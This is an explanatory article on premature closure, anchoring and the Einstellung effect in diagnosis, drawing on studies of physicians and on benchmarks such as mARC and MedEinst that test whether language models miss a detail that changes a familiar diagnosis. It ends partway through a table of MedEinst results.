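# What research on diagnostic error shows about AI systems that settle too early on a familiar answer

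## What does it mean to settle on a diagnosis too early?

A diagnosis is an explanation of a patient's health problem, and doctors almost always have to reach it from incomplete information. In 2015, the US National Academy of Medicine adopted a definition of diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation or to communicate it to the patient. Some errors come from a lost test result or a gap in knowledge. Others happen because a doctor recognises a familiar illness, accepts it and stops looking while the evidence still allows for another diagnosis. This is called premature closure. Researchers have measured it in both doctors and AI models, so research written for physicians now matters to people who build and supervise AI systems.

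Figures for the total harm from diagnostic error are estimates, not direct counts. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) took the number of new US cases of fifteen dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. They multiplied those numbers by known rates of missed or delayed diagnosis and of serious harm, then scaled the result up to all diseases. For 2014, they estimated that diagnostic error killed or permanently disabled 795,000 people. In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) used more recent figures for patient visits and raised the annual estimate to about 909,000, with a plausible range of 684,000 to 1.17 million. He also estimated the rate of diagnostic error at roughly 4% to 10% in hospital wards, emergency departments and primary care.

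The harm figure is uncertain mainly because it comes from a chain of multiplication and scaling, and more conservative assumptions lowered the 2014 total to 549,000. The error rate is even less certain because it depends on what counts as an error. In cancer studies, it can range from under 10% to over 50% depending on how long a delay the researchers tolerate. These numbers cover missed and delayed diagnoses from all causes, so they don't show how many patients premature closure harmed.

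### How doctors reach a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes diagnosis as a loop. The doctor takes a history, examines the patient and perhaps orders tests or consults a colleague. The doctor then forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single condition or a differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the findings and roughly how likely each is). New information shortens the list. When one or two candidates remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. Throughout, the doctor also considers whether there is enough information, and if there isn't, gathers more and repeats the process.

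Doctors usually form a first impression quickly. Experienced doctors match the patient against their mental models of diseases, so a bull's-eye rash immediately brings Lyme disease to mind. If the match is distinctive enough, they may make a diagnosis without any slower analysis. Otherwise, they work through the candidates deliberately, looking for the other findings each should produce. According to the National Academies, experts rely on fast recognition more than novices do and are more accurate when they use it. It becomes unreliable when a disease presents unusually.

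The diagnostic loop has no built-in stopping point. "Absolute certainty in diagnosis is unattainable", the physician Jerome Kassirer wrote in 1989, and he described the task as reducing uncertainty enough to choose treatment well. Doctors therefore often act on a diagnosis that they know may be wrong. For example, they may give antiviral drugs to someone recently exposed to HIV before anyone can tell whether that person is infected, because waiting is riskier. Since doctors routinely act before they are certain, doing so can't be what makes a closure premature.

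### Premature closure, anchoring and the Einstellung effect

Premature closure means both accepting a conclusion before there is enough evidence and no longer considering alternatives. The National Academies give the example of an emergency doctor who sees a patient with recent low back pain and immediately settles on a disc problem. A doctor who thinks a disc problem is most likely but still checks for signs of a spinal infection has not made this error, because she is still considering alternatives.

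The National Academies treat premature closure as another name for "search satisficing", the habit of taking the first answer that fits. But Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, reserve that term for a different error, in which a doctor finds one diagnosis and so overlooks a second one that is also present.

Anchoring is giving early information too much weight and adjusting too little to what comes later. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, give the example of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, that at first looks like a heart attack. The clinician fails to correct the diagnosis when conflicting data come in. The early information may be a conspicuous but misleading finding. It may also be someone else's opinion. For example,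 hospital doctors who receive a patient from the emergency department with the label "heart failure" can pay too little attention to new findings that suggest a different diagnosis.

Anchoring and premature closure often occur together, and Awanzo and Thompson describe anchoring to early perceptions as one route to premature closure. The distinction still matters because more information would help a doctor who closes early but might do little for an anchored one. An anchored doctor may keep ordering tests for days and underrate each result, whereas a doctor who closes early never orders the test.

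The Einstellung effect (from the German for "set" or "attitude") occurs when a familiar way of solving a problem keeps someone from finding the better one that the problem requires. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. Participants learned a method that solved a series of puzzles. When they then tried a similar-looking puzzle that needed a shorter method, many said it had no solution. People who had not learned the old method solved it quickly.

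Experts are also prone to this effect. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an experiment in which strong chess players looked for the shortest win in a position with two checkmates, a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Half of the International Masters found the shorter win, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest group. When the researchers moved one piece so that the well-known checkmate no longer worked, every player found the shorter one. With the familiar solution available, the experts had performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, a gap at which the stronger player almost never loses.

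A second experiment tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. The players said, and believed, that they were searching for an alternative, while their eyes kept returning to the squares of the solution they already had. This evidence comes from chess rather than a ward round, but it gives a reason to be careful when someone sincerely says they "considered other possibilities".

### Base rates and a worked example

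The base rate is how common a condition is among patients of a given kind, before considering any one patient's findings. Pheochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour, classically causes headache, sweating and a rapid heartbeat. A doctor who sees a patient with high blood pressure and all three symptoms may overestimate the chance of the tumour because the symptoms fit so well, forgetting how few such patients have it. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, favours rare diagnoses, whereas premature closure often favours common ones. Advice to "think of rare diseases" can therefore reduce premature closure while making base-rate neglect worse.

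An invented example shows how base rates and findings combine. Of 10,000 patients with the same symptoms, 9,990 have a common condition and 10 have a rare one. One finding occurs in 90% of the rare cases and 2% of the common ones. A second finding occurs at the same rates, and among patients with the same condition, having one finding doesn't change the chance of having the other.

| Patients | With the rare condition | With the common condition | Probability of the rare condition |
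|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Those with the first finding | 9 | about 200 | about 4% |
| Those with both findings | about 8 | about 4 | about 67% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. Each finding is 45 times as frequent in the rare condition as in the common one (90 divided by 2), so each multiplies the odds by 45. The odds of the rare condition start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 22 after the first finding and reach about 2 to 1 after the second. Real findings often overlap, in which case the second raises the odds by less.

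After the first finding, the common condition is still by far the best guess, and a doctor who names it will be right about 96 times in 100. Diagnosing the rare disease at this point would be base-rate neglect. But the roughly 209 patients with that finding include nine of the ten people who have the rare condition, and sending everyone home with the common diagnosis misses all nine. Checking for the second finding would identify about eight of them, with four false alarms.

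So the doctor has to decide both which diagnosis is most probable and whether to close the case, and these decisions are easy to confuse. The evidence at hand settles the first. The second also depends on what another test would cost and how much harm a missed diagnosis would do. In the example, the doctor correctly picked the most probable diagnosis but was wrong to stop there, provided that the rare condition is dangerous enough to justify the second test.

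### When is another test worth it?

How dangerous is enough? Let *p* be the probability of the rare condition, *C* the cost of the further test (its price, the delay, its risks and the trouble that false alarms cause) and *H* the harm of a miss, on the same scale as *C*. Stopping now carries an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Testing costs *C*, if for simplicity the test finds every case and treatment then averts the harm. Testing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is larger than *C*, which is to say when *p* lies above

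**testing threshold = *C* / *H***

Suppose that missing the rare condition is a hundred times as bad as doing the test. Testing is then worthwhile if the probability of the condition is above 1%. The initial probability of 0.1% is too low to justify testing everybody, but the first finding raises it to 4%, which is high enough. If a miss were only ten times as bad as the test, the threshold would be 10%, and a doctor with the same evidence could reasonably stop there. The test in the example misses one rare case in ten, so it takes about 26 tests after the first finding to find one patient. Stopping after the first finding is a mistake if one miss is worse than 26 tests.

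The idea comes from *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). The full version also accounts for the reliability of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment. Pauker and Kassirer also derived a second, higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without further testing.

The threshold for testing can differ greatly between patients with the same suspected disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), reports figures that an earlier study derived from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a hospital patient in stable condition, a rapid genetic test became worthwhile at an 8.2% probability of tuberculosis. For an unstable patient, the figure was 0.08%, about a hundred times lower, because an untreated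 infection is much more dangerous to someone already very ill. These figures leave out the cost of the test. They depend instead on whether the result could change treatment, which the simple formula omits. Below the threshold, tuberculosis would be too improbable to treat even after a positive result.

The formula's result depends on the values put into it, and people disagree about those. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated probability at which doctors should start treating one form of tuberculosis was 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because doctors count harm from needless treatment as worse than equal harm from an untreated disease. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the classic model itself leads to too little testing, because it assumes that every test has a fixed accuracy, although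 many tests return a graded result whose best cut-off depends on how probable the disease was beforehand.

The risk of settling too early does not justify more tests in every case. The National Academies warn that overly aggressive testing harms patients, partly through false positives and ambiguous results that lead to further procedures. The threshold for testing should be very low for conditions such as aortic dissection, where prompt treatment is critical. For a mild illness that clears up on its own, accepting the first plausible diagnosis may be correct.

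### What this means for a language model

A large language model is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given a description of a patient, the model continues the text one word or word fragment at a time, and the result may be a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis or a question. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It might list candidate conditions and compare each with the findings. On the surface, this resembles a doctor's slower, deliberate analysis, but experiments are needed to show whether the steps serve the same purpose.

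A model that reads a case and returns a single diagnosis gives its best guess and, in effect, closes the case, even if its designers never thought of these as separate decisions. It could instead request a missing finding, or decline to answer because the evidence supports no answer, which researchers call abstention. The system around it could also pass the decision to a person or another system, which they call deferral. Escalation, a term hospitals also use, means moving the case to someone with more expertise, authority or tests. All of these take time and somebody's attention, so they belong under *C* in the formula, as a blood test does.

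## What do studies show about doctors who settle too early?

Researchers have studied premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, by reviewing known errors, searching hospital records and running experiments. Reviewers already know how the case ended when they judge the doctor's thinking. Hospital records show what doctors did with real patients, but not why. Experimenters can change one detail and measure its effect, but they usually use written cases, often with students who have nothing at stake.

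### Reviews of known errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) did much to make premature closure well known. It reviewed 100 diagnostic errors by internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine, drawn from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error.

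They found nobody at fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74 cases, and faults in the organisation, such as poor communication, contributed to 65, so 46 cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

The review contains only diagnoses that went wrong. A doctor who settles on the first plausible answer and happens to be right leaves no error to review, so these cases can't show how often early closure leads to a mistake. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) examined 70 recorded sessions in which first-year doctors treated a computerised mannequin. Two assessors saw premature closure in 55 sessions (78.6%), but the doctors reached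 the correct diagnosis in 57. At least 42 sessions must therefore have had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis, and a review of errors would have left them out. The assessors may also have used a low threshold for premature closure. One sign they looked for was failure to consider a thorough list of alternatives, which a doctor may not need when a fasting diabetic patient turns out to have low blood sugar.

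Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers judge the reasoning. *Why do we love to hate ourselves* (2017), a letter to a medical journal, criticises "the hypothesis of special cause", the belief that a wrong diagnosis must come from a fundamentally different kind of thinking than a right one.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, tested how much a case's outcome affects the number of biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and choose from a list the biases in each doctor's reasoning. The ending implied that the doctor was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed incorrect.

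They also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from a professional society devoted to improving diagnosis, so they already knew the subject. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, which makes agreement harder, but real errors are often ambiguous too.

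Doctors who review their own mistakes have the same problem. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and choose from ten biases. Sixty per cent chose anchoring and 58.5% chose premature closure, and the physicians chose about three biases per error. These figures are weak evidence of what the doctors were thinking at the time, because the doctors were explaining errors they remembered vividly, long after learning the right answer.

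Reviewers can agree under narrower conditions. Prakash's two assessors practised together on ten recordings and discussed beforehand how each error might look in each of the four scenarios. They then agreed well on everything except overconfidence, but their agreement doesn't show that the labels identify causes. Prakash and colleagues also found that anchoring and premature closure went together. This was partly a result of how they wrote the questionnaire, because one of the two questions for scoring premature closure asked whether the doctor tended to anchor on an early feature.

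### What doctors did when a note mentioned heart failure

Researchers can use hospital records to compare what doctors did without asking anyone to judge their thinking. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used records from the emergency departments of US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had already been diagnosed with heart failure and came in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and can be fatal.

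Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. Most notes gave a symptom, such as "shortness of breath". In 4.1% of the 108,019 visits, the note also mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues asked whether that mention changed what the doctor did next.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it didn't. When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer if the note mentioned heart failure, about 90 minutes after arrival instead of 75. They also ordered a common blood test for heart failure more often, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%. So these doctors kept investigating, but they tested more for the diagnosis in the note and less for the alternative, which is closer to anchoring than to premature closure.

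Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed an embolism in 1.2% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure and 1.1% of the others, so a lower rate of embolism doesn't justify testing the first group less. But doctors found fewer of that group's embolisms during the emergency visit. Before adjustment, they had found 2 of 43 (5%) when the note mentioned heart failure and 231 of 1,081 (21%) when it didn't. The 5% is based on only two patients, and the comparison assumes that the clots were already there at the first visit. If they were, doctors missed most of them in both groups.

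The main worry is confounding, meaning that some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure had more previous hospital admissions for it, and fewer of them had a rapid heartbeat or a recent cancer diagnosis, both of which raise the suspicion of a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor. They found similar results in a smaller sample of closely matched patients. But the records didn't include everything a doctor would notice, such as coughing up blood or signs of a clot in the leg. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was back, in which case their own account, rather than the nurse's note, may have influenced the doctor.

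The similar 30-day rates are the best evidence against this worry, but they don't rule it out. Given the statistical uncertainty, the patients with the longer note could have had about a fifth less risk of embolism than the others, while testing fell by about a third. Less testing also finds fewer embolisms, so the recorded rate may understate the true risk in the group tested less. Anchoring remains a good explanation, at least for this group of mostly elderly men. The study can't show whether the delay harmed them, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

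### An experiment that timed the reading

Neither the reviews nor the records show the moment a doctor stops considering alternatives. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe this by measuring how long people spent reading. Readers should slow down if a misleading detail creates a conflict between two diagnoses that they need to resolve, and speed up if they accept the first plausible diagnosis and lose interest in the rest.

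The researchers gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each case had three versions: one without a distracting finding (a conspicuous detail that suggests a wrong diagnosis), one with it at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Each student saw all 12 cases once, four in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long students spent on each.

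One case described a heavy drinker with abdominal pain, an irregular liver, spider-like blood vessels on his chest and shrunken testicles. He had cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. His history also mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, with no recent follow-up. If a student answered "recurrent prostate cancer", the judges counted that as an error tied to the distracting finding. They gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

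| Distracting finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors tied to the finding | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 seconds |

The distracting finding reduced accuracy wherever it appeared. Students also gave the specific wrong answer it suggested more than twice as often, so they weren't just confused by extra information. Accuracy looked lower when the finding came first than when it came late, but the difference was not statistically significant.

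Students spent 11% less time per word when the misleading finding came first than in cases without one, a difference of about eight seconds on a 150-word case. They also read the physical examination faster, though it came after the misleading finding and contained some of the best evidence against the diagnosis it suggested. When the finding came last, reading time didn't differ significantly from cases without one. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this pattern as premature closure. The results count against the idea that an early distraction makes people spend longer weighing competing diagnoses.

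The evidence that position matters is weaker than it first appears. Reading time with a late finding falls exactly halfway between reading time with an early finding and with none. The gap between early and late is therefore the same size as the gap between late and none, which was not significant. A finding at the end of a case also can't speed up the reading of anything before it, so a student might settle on a diagnosis after seeing it with hardly any effect on the timings.

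The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers asked the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible without losing accuracy, and to bear in mind that "the first impression is often correct". This may have made students more willing to skim once they had an answer. The instructions can't by themselves explain the differences between the three versions, because they were the same for all three.

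Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that faster reading could reflect confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A student who reads the laboratory results only to check for signs of cancer is still reading but isn't weighing the alternatives. Reading times alone can't distinguish this from stopping early, but the eye-tracking study of chess players described earlier could, because it recorded where people looked.

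### Would a rational doctor be misled too?

Geoff Norman, a researcher on clinical reasoning at McMaster University, questions whether the experiment shows a bias at all. He points out that to a student, the distracting finding is just another piece of clinical information. In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) imagines entering the cases into a program that only applies Bayes' theorem. A history of prostate cancer makes recurrent prostate cancer more likely, so the program would raise the probability of that diagnosis. He reports that he used AI to model the cirrhosis case this way and confirmed the pattern.

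This is a serious objection to treating the fall in accuracy as proof of faulty reasoning. Suppose (with invented numbers) that cirrhosis and recurrent cancer are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. The examination and blood tests favour cirrhosis by 12 to 1, and the history of prostate cancer favours recurrence by 4 to 1. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 12 divided by 4, or 3 to 1 in favour of cirrhosis. The history has lowered the probability of cirrhosis from 92% to 75%, as Norman says it should. But cirrhosis is still more likely than recurrence, so a doctor who must name one diagnosis should name cirrhosis.

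A student who doesn't know that spider-like blood vessels and shrunken testicles point to cirrhosis would think the same examination and tests favour cirrhosis by only 2 to 1. With the history added, she would favour cancer by 2 to 1. She would weigh the evidence correctly as she understands it, but get the wrong answer because she doesn't know what some of it means. This may describe many of the students in the experiment, who scored only 0.27 even without a distraction.

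The order of the evidence doesn't change the calculation, because multiplying by 12 and then dividing by 4 gives the same result as dividing first. A misleading finding would therefore affect Norman's program equally whether it came early or late. He accepts that the students' results differ from the program's in this respect, but calls the difference small. It wasn't statistically significant, so the accuracy figures give little reason to reject his account.

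The reading times are harder to fit into Norman's argument, which is about which diagnosis is most probable. He mentions them, but his imaginary program receives all the data at once and has no reading to cut short. Reading time bears on when to stop looking, and the rare-disease example in the previous section showed that someone can judge the probabilities correctly and still stop at the wrong time. A student could raise the probability of cancer by exactly the right amount and still be too quick to skim the examination.

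A rational reader might also speed up, though. If an early finding makes one diagnosis very likely, the rest of the case is less likely to change the answer and deserves less time. The students had been told to hurry, their answers were anonymous and no patient could be harmed, so skimming may have been reasonable. In a hospital, saving eight seconds wouldn't justify even a small chance of missing cirrhosis. The experiment can't establish that the students would skim in the same way with a patient in front of them.

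Another way to test Norman's objection is to give doctors information that shouldn't affect a rational estimate. *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (Phang, Ravani and colleagues, 2015) did this with 55 residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Most had studied Bayesian reasoning. In some cases, the researchers included features that are typical of a disease but do little to distinguish it from others. Obesity, for example, is common in people with Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, but also in people without it. Adding such features nearly tripled the odds that residents gave to the disease.

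In other cases the residents first rated their agreement with an absurd statement about how common a disease was. One version put the share of young women with marked weight loss who have an overactive thyroid at more than 95%, and another put it below 0.000001%. Statements that favoured the disease roughly doubled the odds the residents gave it. They would not have affected a program that applied Bayes' theorem with correct figures.

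So doctors sometimes depart from Bayesian reasoning in ways that Norman's argument doesn't cover. But the residents had only 90 seconds per estimate, and some may have taken a very specific figure as a hint from the researchers. Phang and colleagues measured only how probable the residents thought a disease was, not whether they stopped looking, so the results support anchoring more directly than premature closure.

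### Faulty habits or missing knowledge?

Researchers have long disagreed about why doctors settle too early. Some blame general habits of thought. Norman attributes the strongest version of this view to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that limited working memory forces people to rely on mental shortcuts, and that education and experience do little to correct the resulting biases. Others who share the view are more hopeful and want to teach doctors to recognise biases, though Norman sees little evidence that this reduces errors.

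The other side blames gaps in specific knowledge. A doctor may know both diseases well in general but not know which findings tell them apart. Al Essa and colleagues take this view, even though they designed an experiment to detect premature closure. They think premature closure results from doctors' confidence in a misleading early diagnosis: "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." Norman agrees that premature closure is a convenient label for how someone reaches a wrong diagnosis, not its cause.

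The review of 100 errors seems to favour the first camp, since it found so few gaps in knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) put the figure at only about 3% in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, but they argue that reviewers can see what went wrong more easily than why. In one of the reviewed cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white blood cell count. The count had been stable for some time, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving a finding too much weight. But the doctor may equally have known about the disorder without knowing that it could cause a high count, and so have had no alternative to the obvious explanation.

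Mamede and colleagues tested the role of knowledge in availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, with 62 residents in Rotterdam. They first tried to induce the bias by having the residents assess cases of certain diseases. The residents then diagnosed new cases that resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. For example, a resident who had read about inflammatory bowel disease might then get a case of coeliac disease. Finally, the residents saw a series of findings for each disease and had two seconds per finding to say whether it belonged to that disease. The researchers scored knowledge using only the findings that distinguish the disease from similar ones.

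On the four cases where the researchers expected a bias, the less knowledgeable half of the residents wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half. The two groups had similar years of practice and similar experience with the diseases. Both groups also took about 79 seconds per case, so the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by taking more time.

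Both groups spent about four seconds longer on these cases than on the others, the opposite of what Al Essa and colleagues found with an early distraction. This may be because a recent similar case affects people differently from a misleading detail in the case itself, or because the residents had more training than the students. Either way, a wrong diagnosis doesn't always come with faster reading.

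The attempt to induce bias in this experiment had no significant effect on the residents as a whole, and its effect on the less knowledgeable group just missed significance. The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in some other way. Staal and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, had trouble inducing availability bias and could attribute very few errors to it.

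A stronger test is to give people the knowledge and see whether it protects them. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede and another team randomly assigned 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals to practise telling apart either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. A week later, they tried to bias all the residents and tested them on both groups of diseases. Mamede and colleagues later summarised the result by saying that the added knowledge made residents less susceptible to the bias. Because the assignment was random, differences in ability or temperament are unlikely to explain this.

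The experiments are good evidence that knowing the distinguishing findings helps doctors resist a misleading diagnosis, but they don't show that missing knowledge causes most premature closure in practice. In Prakash's simulations, all the first-year doctors knew how the simulated conditions present, and the assessors still saw premature closure in most sessions. That knowledge may have been enough to reach the correct diagnosis in most sessions, but it didn't make the doctors consider more alternatives. Knowing that a finding rules out the obvious diagnosis also doesn't help a doctor who never checks for that finding.

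The balance probably varies from case to case. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, an international study using five hormone disorders, physicians got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. For primary aldosteronism, in which the body makes too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure, the most common cause of error was inadequate knowledge, in 6 of 13 wrong diagnoses. For pheochromocytoma, the rare tumour from the previous section, the most common cause was premature closure, in 6 of 8. Hindsight may have biased these judgements of cause, as it may any others, and the numbers are small. But across the study, lack of knowledge was no more common a cause of error in the rarer diseases than in the more familiar ones, so the results don't fit a simple rule that doctors miss rare diseases because they don't know them.

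## Do AI models miss the detail that changes a familiar diagnosis?

Some diagnostic errors happen because nobody looked for the decisive finding. The tests in this section mostly rule out that cause for language models by putting the decisive evidence in the text the model reads. Even so, models often give a tempting wrong answer. Reasoning models have become much better at using a detail that makes the familiar answer impossible. They have more trouble with a detail that only makes another diagnosis more likely, and a confident wrong suggestion still misleads many of them.

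### The patient with no brain

In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) introduced the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that imitate the US medical licensing exam. They wrote the questions to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one.

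One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old who takes warfarin and aspirin. Both drugs make bleeding more likely, so a doctor would normally worry about a bleed in the brain. This patient can't have one because he has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the brain never formed. The right answer is to obtain more history, since the question omits how long he has been lethargic. GPT-4o chose to give him plasma and vitamin K, which counteract warfarin. Its explanation was that his lethargy and abnormal brainwave recording suggested a bleed inside the skull.

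Working out that a missing organ can't bleed doesn't take specialist training. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate, so that wrong answers would more likely reflect inflexible reasoning than ignorance.

The first round covered models available by December 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Several models did no better than guessing. When asked about a boy with no usable arm, o1 recommended measuring his blood pressure on his forehead and mentioned specialised forehead cuffs, which don't exist.

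A year later, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75% over 15 runs, against 66% for the physicians. The difference was not statistically significant, because with only five physicians, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also did about as well as the physicians. Models without the extra reasoning step still did poorly.

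Shidara and colleagues then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had missed. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of the 20 and reliably wrong on five, with no clear result on the other four. So the model doesn't always fail where physicians do, which matters for anyone who wants to use one to check the other. But the physicians were bound to do badly on questions chosen because they had missed them. If the researchers had chosen the 20 questions Claude most often got wrong, the physicians would have looked better by comparison for the same reason.

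The rise from 50% to 75% may also overstate the progress. Kim and colleagues put the questions online in February 2025, before several of the newer models came out, so some models may have been trained on them. The questions also describe strange cases, such as a man who has spent his whole life on a space station. A high score shows that a model can follow a deduction when a detail flatly contradicts the usual answer, but real patients with unusual diseases seldom present such a clear contradiction.

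### Pairs of cases that differ in one finding

A wrong answer on mARC doesn't show whether the model would have answered the ordinary version of the question correctly. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing models on pairs of cases. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases, built from a large collection of computer-generated patients.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain and is short of breath. His heart is racing, his blood oxygen is low, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the original case, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The changed case differs only in his own history, which now includes a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg, instead of a collapsed lung. Such a clot can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary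 embolism. A model that answers "collapsed lung" both times has missed the detail that changes the diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues measure how often this happens among the pairs where the model got the original case right:

**trap rate = pairs where the model correctly diagnoses the original case and repeats that diagnosis for the changed case / pairs where it correctly diagnoses the original case**

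GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly and had a trap rate of 51.9%. Out of 100 pairs, it got about 54 original cases right. In 28 of those 54 pairs it repeated the diagnosis when it should have changed it, in 16 it got both cases right, and in 10 it gave a different wrong diagnosis. The trap rate excludes the other 46 pairs, where it misdiagnosed the original case.

These figures don't mean that GPT-5 would miss half of all unusual patients. Chen and colleagues chose original cases in which the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses were less than half a percentage point apart, so that a model couldn't solve them just by knowing which disease is more common. A model could therefore fail an original case by naming a diagnosis that was nearly as likely as the official one. A doctor faced with the young man's chest pain would check for both conditions, but the test counts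 only one diagnosis as correct.

The answers are also less certain than in an ordinary exam. A language model wrote the changed cases, and a pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three other models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the new evidence pointed to the new diagnosis. Those three models were also among the ones tested. Four experienced physicians then reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them. This is a substantial check, though it is easier to approve a proposed diagnosis than to reach it unaided. In the chest-pain case, the old clot makes an embolism much more likely, but a smoker with a family history of collapsed lung could still have a collapsed lung. Chen and colleagues treat the clot as ruling that out in their analysis.

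### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models learn the usual patterns so well that they become overconfident in them and less able to depart from them, a conclusion they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original cases, but both had trap rates above 50%. On mARC, by contrast, the stronger reasoning models did best.

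Breaking the trap rate into its parts resolves some of the contradiction. The table gives results per 100 pairs for three general models and Lingshu-7B, a small medical model. The counts don't always add up because of rounding.

| Model | Original case right | Of these: trapped | Of these: both cases right | Of these: third diagnosis | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 52% |
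| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 43% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 37% |

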